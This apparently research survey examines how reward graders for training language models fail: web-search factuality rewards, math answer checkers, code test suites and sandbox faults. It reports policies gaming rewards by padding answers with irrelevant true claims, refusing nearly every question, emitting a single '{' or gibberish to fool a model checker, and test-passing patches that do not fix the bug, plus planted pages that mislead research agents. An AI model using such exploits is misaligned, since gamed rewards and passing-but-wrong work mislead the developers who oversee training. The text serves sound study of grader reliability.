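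Search engines are probably better at confirming true claims than at refuting false ones. People write pages about the awards an actor won, but hardly anyone writes one to deny an award that a language model made up. False dates and places are easier to refute, since a page with the right birthday contradicts every wrong one. With q₁ at 0.7 and q₂ at 0.3, the support rule would keep more than twice as much of the signal.

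J describes random errors, but evidence is missing more often for obscure people, local events and complicated claims. A policy trained with a support rule can therefore raise its reward by avoiding true statements on such subjects. If it is trained with a contradiction rule instead, it can invent details about them with little risk of losing reward.

### Binary RAR

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, got good results with a strict version of a pure contradiction rule, despite the apparent weakness of such rules. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 0 if the grader finds any contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. The grader's instructions explicitly allow information that the documents don't contain.

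To save time, Chen and colleagues collected the pages before training. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, they searched Google with the reference response and saved up to ten pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and the language model Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole response in one pass, without splitting it into claims. This made training two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward.

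Dropping prompts with few pages removes the cases where a contradiction rule is weakest, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the reward would work on obscure topics. Searching with the reference response finds pages about the facts in that response. If a rollout brings up other facts, the saved pages may not cover them, and a false claim about them would then earn full reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the saved pages can miss information, but expect them to expose most wrong answers.

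The table below gives the hallucination rates from their main results. For long answers, the rate is the share of incorrect claims. For short answers, it is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly when it was allowed to say "I don't know".

| Model | Reward in training | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% |
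| Qwen3-8B | Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% |

On short-answer questions, much of the gain came from declining to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, the trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. In biographies, the number of claims per response fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). The model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the overall quality of answers, fell from 54.7 to 53.9, compared with a drop to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward.

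The comparison probably favours Binary RAR, because the VeriScore reward in this experiment used the same saved pages as evidence, whereas the original VeriScore method runs a new search for every claim. If the saved pages didn't cover a true claim, it earned nothing under VeriScore, which rewards supported claims, but did no harm under Binary RAR, which penalises contradictions. Missing evidence may therefore explain part of the gap.

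One likely reason the contradiction rule worked at all is that a single contradiction is enough to fail a response. Before training, a typical biography had about 21 claims that the evaluation counted as incorrect. If all were false and the search exposed each with a probability of only 10 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one contradiction would still be 1 − 0.9²¹, or 89 per cent. After training, about five such claims remained, and the same calculation gives 41 per cent. The rule therefore makes up for a weak search when responses contain many false claims, but is less likely to catch a response that contains only a few.

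### The price for correct answers

By the same arithmetic, an all-or-nothing score also fails many correct answers. If the grader wrongly marks each true claim as contradicted with a probability of 2 per cent, a response with 20 true claims passes with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, and fails the other 33 per cent of the time. A proportional score, equal to the share of claims not marked as contradicted, falls by only 2 per cent on average.

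With the same grader, the all-or-nothing score fails 10 per cent of correct answers with five claims and 55 per cent of those with forty, so it favours short answers even when everything in the long ones is true. These figures assume that the grader's errors on different claims are independent. They probably were not, because Qwen3-32B checked each response as a whole, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

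The proportional score loses some of its benefit in group-relative training. When all eight rollouts in a group are fully correct and have 20 claims each, false contradictions make their rewards unequal 96 per cent of the time under either rule. The proportional rewards differ by only about 0.05, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these gaps into advantages of ordinary size. The proportional score helps more when the group also contains bad answers. It gives 0.95 to a correct response with one false contradiction and 0.75 to a response with five false claims, while the all-or-nothing rule gives both 0.

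Chen and colleagues also tried a proportional contradiction score, reasoning that it would suffer less from retrieval noise because, if all the retrieved pages are irrelevant, every response gets the same reward and the group has no effect on the update. A support rule would also treat all responses alike in that case, giving each 0. The two rules differ when the pages cover only part of the topic, because a support rule then favours whichever response happens to match them.

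In the experiment, the policy exploited the proportional score by adding correct but less relevant statements, and the quality of its answers fell. Binary RAR could also be exploited. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too small, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, since even an empty answer would contain no contradictions.

*Only Say What You Know* later found smaller effects when it used both rewards as baselines for a different method and measured VeriScore averages over five benchmarks. Binary RAR changed the score of Qwen3-4B from 60.6 to 59.7 and that of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 65.8, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.1. The VeriScore reward gave similar results. VeriScore also counts how many supported claims an answer contains, so a model that simply says less gains less on VeriScore than on hallucination rate. This could explain part of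 the disagreement, as could differences in prompts and training settings.

### True claims that do not answer the question

A grader can find strong evidence for a claim that is irrelevant to the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives an example from early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The grader counted each of these facts as a supported claim.

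The reward in that paper tries to prevent this with a third term. It is −1 for a response in the wrong format, and otherwise

r = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and w is 1 if a language model prefers the response to the original model's. The paper tested several combinations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column below shows how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

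| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model in the third row had the best factuality scores but gave the worst answers. The paper traced this to general statements that were true but less relevant. Adding the relevance term lowered precision slightly but improved the answers, and this version became the paper's main model.

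The relevance term adds at most 0.1, which may not always be enough to deter padding. Suppose a response has ten claims about the right person, five of them supported. Its first term is 5/11, or 0.45. If the policy adds 20 true but general statements, the term rises to 25/31, or 0.81. The response gains 0.35 and loses only 0.1, even if it then fails to win the comparison.

Amatya and colleagues, who call this method FactGRPO, repeated the training and found examples of the problem. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information on him and described what garden designers do. The first term of the reward was 0.93 for this answer. That run did not include the relevance term, but in a second run that did, the reward also rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

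In that second run, 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. Amatya and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, but it was the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers, and the highest was 46 per cent. Removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's count of supported claims by an average of 1.1 per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. The reward clearly gives credit for such claims, but this short training run does not show that the policy learned to make more of them.

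A relevance filter would be the obvious remedy, and SAFE has one. Song and colleagues removed it because it also deleted claims worth checking. Zhao and colleagues left it out of BAFE too, after finding no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. Omitting the filter may be reasonable when measuring a finished model, but it is riskier in training, because the update reinforces irrelevant claims whenever they raise the score. Filters are also still not very accurate. When Amatya and colleagues had two annotators check a language model's filtering, the annotators agreed with 99 per cent of its decisions to keep a claim as relevant, but only 55 per cent of its decisions to remove one.

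### A search that could not find a page

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, apply the same kind of check to a model's reasoning. A language model splits the reasoning into single facts and compares each with passages from a stored knowledge base. The reward has three parts:

R = r_format + r_correct + r_fact

The first part of the reward scores format and is 1 or −1. The second is 2 for a correct final answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The third is the share of facts in the reasoning that the passages support, or 0 if there are no facts to check.

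Tests that left out parts of the reward suggest that the factual check added little. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a model trained on format alone answered 74.0 per cent wrongly. Adding the factual check raised this to 80.7 per cent, or 20 more wrong answers. Training on format and correctness gave 60.7 per cent wrong answers, and the full reward gave 57.7 per cent. On the Chinese version of the test, the full reward gave 58.3 per cent wrong answers, compared with 41.0 per cent without the factual check. The factual check rewards true statements, but a chain of true statements can still end in a wrong guess.

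When Amatya and colleagues trained another model with this reward on open-ended prompts, the factual part stopped working because the software looked up Wikipedia pages by title and the prompts were questions. The model also never produced the required format, so only the correctness part of the reward varied between rollouts. A developer who looked only at the total reward could have missed the failure of the factual part, because the other two parts still produced numbers.

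The original set-up had a second fault. The software removed the marker that opens the model's reasoning before passing the text to the fact checker. The checker then extracted 5.3 facts per response instead of 11.8, and found none in two fifths of the responses, which scored 0 on this part regardless of their content. Fixing the fault restored the signal but did not solve a larger problem, which was that several training runs ended with the model refusing nearly every question.

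The reward itself favours refusal whenever p, the chance of a correct answer, is below two thirds, because an attempt receives 3p − 1 on average and a refusal receives 1. Training collapsed into refusals at the learning rate in the released code, or without a preliminary stage of supervised training. With that stage and the paper's learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2 per cent. The released model, however, refused 93.0 per cent of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2 per cent before training. Its reported accuracy, which excludes refusals, rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, although the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

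### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL, FactGRPO and three other methods. Two of these, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from stored examples ranked or labelled by a factuality score. The third, FAITH, uses an estimate of the model's knowledge. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on biographies, general factual instructions and two sets of short questions.

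No method gave a significant overall gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only because it answered with a word or two and averaged 0.4 supported claims per response. FactGRPO made one small but significant gain. With irrelevant claims removed, its VeriScore on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, FactGRPO's accuracy fell by 18 points.

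The choice of evidence had a larger effect than the choice of method. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results. The untrained model's answers were the same, but its precision dropped from 35.1 to 14.0 per cent because the articles supported fewer of its claims. On web evidence, the largest gap between the untrained model and a trained one was 7 points among the methods with long answers. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model on web evidence but significantly above it on Wikipedia. RewardAgent's scores also changed when Peng and colleagues switched its evidence source, though part of the change may have been variation between runs.

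Other parts of the evaluation were unstable too. When the team ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Replacing the judge for short answers changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. Changing K, the typical number of claims, could move the combined score by more than 0.1 for the same answers. A difference of a few points between two rewards means little unless it remains when the evaluation is rerun, the judge is replaced or K is changed.

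The reproduction provides little evidence about the full method. The team trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. In the team's comparison with the original paper, biography precision rose by 1.1 points, whereas the paper had reported a rise from 25.9 to 47.1 per cent. The team also trained each method only once, on one base model, and had to replace several unreleased components of the original.

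However, in at least one case, training on an imperfect search-based score led to an improvement that did not depend on the evidence source. The released FactAlign model, which was trained on SAFE scores, beat its starting model by 2.7 points on a combined score of precision and recall. The gain was 3.1 points when a 2021 copy of Wikipedia replaced web search.

### Outdated, conflicting and planted pages

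Most of the errors so far came from missing text or from misreading accurate text. Pages can also be wrong or out of date. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that extracts facts from retrieved pages, turns them into a checklist and rewards an answer for every item it contains. The paper gives the example of a question about the iPhone 17 Pro's camera. If the document collection predates the phone's release, the search returns similar-looking pages about other things. The checklist would then reward an answer about an older camera and penalise a correct one.

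Their remedy is to have a language model compare each passage with the time the question refers to and discard passages that don't fit. In the terms used here, this turns a tool inaccuracy into a tool failure. The grader no longer relies on a wrong page, but it may have no page, and the reward then depends on the rule for missing evidence.

Saving pages in advance, as Chen and colleagues did, makes outdated evidence more persistent. The grader uses the same old page each time the prompt comes up in training, so the error does not average out. The grader may also fail to detect the error. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the judges often accepted a record that wrongly listed replaced standards as still in force.

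Song and colleagues found conflicting pages for only 7 of the 320 claims they sampled. But one wrong page can outweigh several correct ones in VeriScore, which accepts a claim only if no search result contradicts any part of it, and in Binary RAR, which fails a whole response over one contradiction. BAFE, by contrast, accepts a false claim without a web search if the Wikipedia page supports it.

Someone may also publish false pages so that a search will find them. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this on research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. Agents often adopted the planted false conclusion on tasks they had solved correctly before, sometimes even after retrieving decisive evidence against it. A grader that checks one claim at a time could be easier or harder to mislead than these question-answering agents. The training experiments with Binary RAR, FactGRPO and KnowRL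 did not include planted pages, so they don't show how much such an attack would change a policy.

The effect of a planted page would depend on the combining rule. If the rule credits claims that have support, a page that repeats a false claim can get it credited. If the rule penalizes claims that are contradicted, an obscure false claim may pass without a planted page, and the planted page does harm by contradicting true claims. A grader that searches only pages saved before training would at least be safe from anything published later. All of this can happen without the policy's involvement, but a policy that can influence what its grader finds creates a further problem.

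## Calculators, algebra systems and code execution in the grader

Graders that rely on computation give wrong rewards mostly because of errors in the steps around the computation, since a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong. A program has to convert a free-text answer into a form it can compute with, then decide which differences from the reference answer matter. If the answer is itself a program, the reward depends on how well the tests are written and whether the machine runs them properly.

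### How a program compares two answers

Take the coat problem again. The reference answer is 75, and a response ends with "so the coat costs $75.00". A typical numerical grader works in five steps:

1. Extract the answer. The program looks for an agreed marker, such as a box around the final answer, or takes the last number in the text.
2. Parse it. The program converts the text into a number or a formula. Models often write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, so this step needs software that reads LaTeX.
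3. Normalise it. The program removes details that should not matter, here the dollar sign and the two zeros.
4. Compare it with the reference. Many graders first check whether the two texts are identical, and then whether the numbers agree within a tolerance. If both checks fail, an algebra system subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero.
5. Give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

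A careless extraction rule can let wrong answers through. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a mathematics checker that took the first number in a response accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer cut this to 28, and a stricter numerical comparison cut it to zero. The wrong responses were test cases meant to expose weaknesses, so a policy would probably produce them less often. Extraction matters for ordinary responses too. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that it can shift a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

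Parsing can alter the reference answer as well as the response. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a reference answer directly can change the expression, in which case the grader compares a correct response with the wrong reference. It also notes that Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker, can fail on problems with several answers.

Units cause trouble during normalisation. If the program deletes them, the wrong answer "75 cents" earns a reward in the coat problem. If it keeps them, "75 dollars" may not match 75. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give a harder case, in which the reference angle is π/4 and the response is 45°. The two are equal, but a program that drops the degree sign compares 0.785 with 45.

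In the algebra step, the two answers are equal if their difference simplifies to zero. If it doesn't, they may still be equal, because the software may have missed the right simplification. No algorithm can decide equality for every expression with sines, exponentials and absolute values. Some simplifications also take very long, so graders set a time limit. A correct answer gets no reward if the grader scores a timeout or crash as 0.

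### How close is close enough

Graders need a tolerance because correct answers are often rounded. With a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, an answer x matches a reference g if

|x − g| ≤ 0.0001 × |g|

If g is 2/3, the allowed gap is about 0.00007. The answer 0.6667 is off by 0.00003 and passes, while 0.67 is off by 0.003 and fails.

The same rule accepts some wrong answers when the reference is a large whole number. For a reference of 1,000, the allowed gap is 0.1, so 1,001 fails. For 10,000, the allowed gap is 1, so 10,001 passes. For a million, the grader accepts anything within 100. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found this pattern in one of four checkers. The checker rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more, so its overall error rate of 16 per cent understates how often it fails on large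 numbers.

Checkers for scientific outputs have the same problem. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) audited a checker on 1,200 outputs of known validity. The checker wrongly accepted three of the 800 invalid outputs. Two of these had a circuit value changed by one unit, which was within the relative tolerance. The checker wrongly rejected six of the 400 valid outputs, all surfaces with the right geometry but a different mesh.

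Setting the tolerance to zero creates new errors, because computers usually store decimals as floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits. Adding 0.1 and 0.2, for example, gives 0.30000000000000004 instead of 0.3. A relative tolerance has the same problem when the reference answer is 0, because the allowed gap is then also 0. The sine of π should be 0, but standard software returns about 0.0000000000000001, so the grader rejects it. A grader that converts both answers to floating-point numbers can also treat different answers as equal, even with no tolerance, because some neighbouring whole numbers above 2⁵³ (roughly nine quadrillion) share one stored value. Comparing whole numbers exactly and applying a tolerance only to decimals avoids most of these cases.

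### Xin's audit of four checkers

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. If a checker rejects one of these rewrites, the rejection must be a false negative, so nobody has to judge it by hand. The four checkers were two configurations of Math-Verify, a text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project, and a cascade that compares text, then numbers, and then expressions using the algebra library SymPy.

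| Checker | Accepted | No verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath normaliser | 95.2% | 0% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade with SymPy | 87.3% | 12.7% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 0% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 0% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

These grading errors have very little to do with mathematics. Both versions of Math-Verify accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected it when a full stop or line break followed. An earlier explanation attributed such failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, which would be much harder to fix than trailing punctuation or whitespace.

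Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answers it is meant to handle, so the percentages in the table cover different groups of rewrites. Over all 31,266 rewrites, Xin's counts imply acceptance rates of about 87, 87, 80 and 42 per cent, in the order of the table. The normaliser no longer leads because it rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. The two versions of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the rewrites, so a training report that names only the library omits a setting that can change the reward.

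The cascade was right about every rewrite it judged. All its failures were crashes during parsing, which Xin counted separately from rejections. A training program that scores crashes as zero would withhold the reward from about one in eight of these correct answers. Crashes can also make a checker look better than it is, since one that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have no false positives.

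Settings also affect whether the grader accepts answers in unusual forms. One version of Math-Verify accepted every answer in scientific notation and the other accepted none. With a unit added, the acceptance rates were 100 and 50 per cent. Xin doesn't count these rejections as faults, because a developer may want a strict format, but the developer then needs to specify that format to the policy.

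The audit did not use real responses, and policies don't add a full stop to every answer. A grader that extracts answers from a box would also ignore a full stop after the box. But checkers do reject many correct answers in practice. TinyV, a large audit of rejected responses, found that 38.5 per cent of the rejections were mistakes.

### Rules and models on real answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GPT-4o supplied the trusted labels, and two people who checked 1,000 examples closely agreed with it. The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 98 per cent. The table shows their recall, the share of right answers they accept.

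| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl, mainly text matching | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Recall is one minus the false-negative rate, so J equals recall if false positives are negligible. Math-Verify would then preserve 95 per cent of the signal on MATH but less than half on general science. Recall also fell as the answering models got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models can solve the hardest problems, whose answers tend to be complicated. The checker is therefore most likely to reject correct answers to the problems that models rarely solve.

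A hybrid grader can recover some of these answers by checking each answer with rules first, then having a language model recheck only those that the rules reject. With a small untrained model as the second checker, recall on the DeepScaleR dataset rose from 93.5 to 96.8 per cent, while precision fell from 99.5 to 98.6 per cent. A policy trained with the hybrid grader averaged 57.3 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 per cent for one trained with rules alone.

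Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. On answers that the rules had rejected, its average recall rose from 49 to 62 per cent and its precision from 68 to 73 per cent. But it did worse as part of the grader. After about 450 training iterations, the rewards it gave rose far above those given by GPT-4o, because the policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the checker often accepted as correct. Because the second stage checks only answers that the rules have already rejected, every mistake it makes in the policy's favour is a new false positive.

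Simple tricks also fooled many models that had not been fine-tuned. One pattern fooled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in 77.9 per cent of cases. xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, was the exception. The six main patterns fooled its larger version at most 1.1 per cent of the time, and when Huang and colleagues used that version in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Most of these checkers were small models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones.

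The extra risk is easier to justify when answers are hard to verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with rule-based and model-based checkers and found that a strong model mattered most in those cases. For competition problems with numerical answers, rules may be enough.

### CoSineVerifier

None of the models in that study could run code, so they had to work out equivalences without tools. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) built a checker that can compute them. They point out that a rule-based checker can fail to match 2*2 with 4, while a language model makes mistakes when it compares large matrices or substitutes physical constants. CoSineVerifier, a language model with four billion parameters, reads the question, the response and the reference answer, then decides whether it needs a tool. It can write a Python program or call a unit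 converter, and it reads the output before giving its verdict.

Training had two stages. The first used 29,339 short examples in which a model had called a tool and reached the right verdict. Without this stage, the checker made faulty calls and often got stuck in a loop of them. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 9,456 difficult examples, with these rewards:

| Verdict | With a tool | Without a tool |
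|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

Using a tool adds 0.5 in both rows, so a useless or misleading call gets the same bonus as a helpful one. Hu and colleagues found that this kind of bonus made their grader search far too much. Feng and colleagues' training method prevents the bonus alone from causing an update, because it drops groups in which the verdicts are all right or all wrong. Their finished checker used only 95 tokens per verdict on average.

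Between the two stages, the accuracy of verdicts that involved a tool rose from 76.9 to 90.0 per cent. Some of this rise may have another cause, since a model that earns a bonus for calling tools may start to call them on easier questions. The benchmark results, in per cent, give a fuller comparison:

| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier with tools | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
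| CoSineVerifier without tools, same size | 95.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Its starting model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507) | 94.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 96.1 | 88.7 | 87.5 |

The version with tools beat a much larger model on all three tests. The version without tools started from a slightly different model and gave its verdict without reasoning, so tools may not explain all of the difference between the first two rows.

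If the errors fall equally on right and wrong responses, the rise in accuracy from 76.9 to 90.0 per cent lifts J from 0.54 to 0.80. The Python interpreter is unlikely to have caused the errors in the remaining 10 per cent. The checker can still write code for the wrong quantity, or compute both values correctly and misjudge whether they match. Many difficult cases also involve little calculation. Feng and colleagues sorted about 63,000 cases on which other models' verdicts had differed, and calculation, precision and simplification accounted for 36 per cent. Most of the rest involved mismatched sequences, wrong formats or missing parts of an answer, and in 6 per cent the question or the reference was defective.

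CoSineVerifier did better as a reward than the other checkers in the comparison. Feng and colleagues trained the same policy with each checker on 42,000 competition problems and tested the resulting models on AIME, an American school competition. They report gains of 1.7 to 6.6 points on the 2024 problems and 1.8 to 6.0 points on the 2025 problems. Each year has only 30 problems, so the smallest gain is about half a problem, averaged over 32 attempts. The experiment did not test whether a policy can fool CoSineVerifier with tricks like the "{".

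### Checking single steps

A correct final answer can follow from a faulty derivation, so some graders also score the steps. *SCI-PRM* (2026) trains such a grader for scientific problems in which the policy itself calls tools. To label the training examples, the system runs the tool calls and records the output or the error message. It then continues the solution several times from each step. A step counts as good only if enough continuations reach the known answer. A language model also checks whether the step used a suitable tool, gave it the right inputs and used the output as returned.

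Running a calculation can't show that it was the right one to run. The continuations are meant to test that, but they do so only indirectly, because a later step may correct a bad one, and the model may be too weak to finish from a sound one. Findeis and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem when they built their judge. In early tests, an ordinary code interpreter did not transfer well to mathematics, so they built a separate checker with instructions to validate the arithmetic.

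Proof checkers such as Lean go further and verify every step of a formal proof. But Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement correctly. They cite a system that translates answers automatically and then proves them. Its precision was 84.5 per cent, so about one in six answers it accepted was wrong.

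### Tests that accept wrong programs

For programming tasks, the grader usually runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while the other already passes and should keep passing. In *SWE-Master* (2026), as in many such systems, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Passing the tests proves only that the program handles the cases they cover. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined this weakness in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from Python projects. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix. In 11 tasks (22.4 per cent), a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. One such patch changed its settings only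 for the exact file names in the test.

The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave 28.6 per cent, but three of the 14 tasks it counted as exploitable had passed only because the attacking model had written the reference fix. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8 per cent of the tasks on average. Counting only differences on inputs from the bug report lowers the figures to 8.2 per cent for the first attacker and 21.8 per cent for the second. Both attackers could see part of the reference fix, which a policy in training normally cannot.

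Rajan's audit of real training data is closer to what a policy would encounter in training. Rajan examined patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train a coding model. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 169 gave different results from it on a case from the task description, and a language model judged 60 of these (6.9 per cent of the 873) to be wrong. In other reviews by models, the share ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent. The rate was 5.4 per cent in a second dataset and 2.3 per cent in a third, though no person labelled any of these cases.

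Estimates of how many passing programs are wrong vary widely with the definition of "wrong". *TestJack* (2026) generated additional tests for 4,487 passing runs on coding benchmarks. By Rajan's account, these tests refuted 34.4 per cent of the runs overall and 43.5 per cent on a benchmark called DeepSWE. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9 per cent) as wrong. However, 542 of the 1,344 (40 per cent) differed from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to TestJack's 43.5 per cent. The two audits used different models and runs, but much of the gap between 0.9 and 43.5 per cent may come from how strictly each treated such differences.

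*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that a gap in the tests, unlike a random error, stays the same throughout training, so the same wrong program earns a reward every time. More tests help close such gaps. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a code checker that accepted printed output passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Checking the returned value instead reduced that to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

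### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also require something that the task never asked for, or that no correct solution can deliver. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the policy had to set up a service for uploading log files. The supplied server accepted a file only through a form field named "file", but the final test sent the data without any form field and required the upload to succeed. The policy's solution passed the other three tests but received a reward of 0.

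Rajan summarises OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks for such defects. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests for at least 59.4 per cent of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because defective tests can make a task look hard. In a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken in some way.

Stricter tests can make this worse. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding these tests without first running them on the reference fix would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

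Other tests give different results for the same program. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) lists the main causes as tests that depend on timing, the order in which they run, a random seed or the network, and programs whose parallel parts finish in varying order. The project discarded 6.8 per cent of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4 per cent from another because of such inconsistent results. In the first collection, many of the discarded tests relied on the local time zone or on the order of items in a set, which Python does not guarantee.

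### When the sandbox fails

Even good tests give wrong rewards if the machine that runs them fails. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of this problem. Training kept crashing or improved only slowly, so the team spent considerable effort on its learning algorithm. An audit of early rollouts then showed that about 16 per cent contained at least one sandbox fault.

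Two faults stood out. The disks holding the sandbox images were about 95 per cent full at peak times, and the constant clean-up slowed everything down so much that 6 to 7 per cent of rollouts timed out. A bug also overwrote some system settings, so certain graders read the wrong values, which corrupted the results of another 6 to 7 per cent of samples and in effect reversed their rewards. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2 per cent and training collapses became about a tenth as frequent. The team also changed other parts of its training system for this version, so the repairs may not explain the whole improvement.

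*iCoder-27B* (2026) similarly reports that compiler crashes, simulation timeouts and hardware failures had all counted against the policy, which was therefore learning from faults it had not caused. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found graders that needed network access and code repositories that had not been fully built. It also found the opposite fault in 2.5 per cent of cases, where the grader itself applied the reference fix before running the tests, so any submission could pass.

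A fault does more or less harm depending on how many rollouts in the group it affects. If all eight runs crash and score 0, or if the grader applies the reference fix to all eight, the group has no effect on the update. *Code-A1* (2026) stops each run after 10 seconds, retries failed executions up to five times, and then gives 0 to samples that still don't respond, on the grounds that all samples in the group will have the same reward. But if eight rollouts are all correct and only one times out, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33. The rollout that timed out then has an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct solution, while the others have +0.38.

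Some of the worst faults raise no error. One of Rajan's own scripts applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests. None of the 25 patches it was meant to check applied cleanly, so the script would have reported test results for incompletely patched programs.

### Which way the errors lean

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. The two rules for web search in the previous section help to explain why. An answer checker gives a reward only when it finds a match, so it tends towards false negatives, rejecting any correct answer written in a form that its programmer did not foresee. Test suites tend towards false positives because they give a reward unless a test fails, and so accept any wrong behaviour that their author did not think to test.

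A loose tolerance makes an answer checker accept wrong numbers, while a test written around one particular solution rejects other correct programs. Rajan found a mixture of these errors in graders for scientific tasks. Of 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output, four accepted values scaled or corrupted beyond the stated precision, and one gave full reward to a table with missing values because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum.

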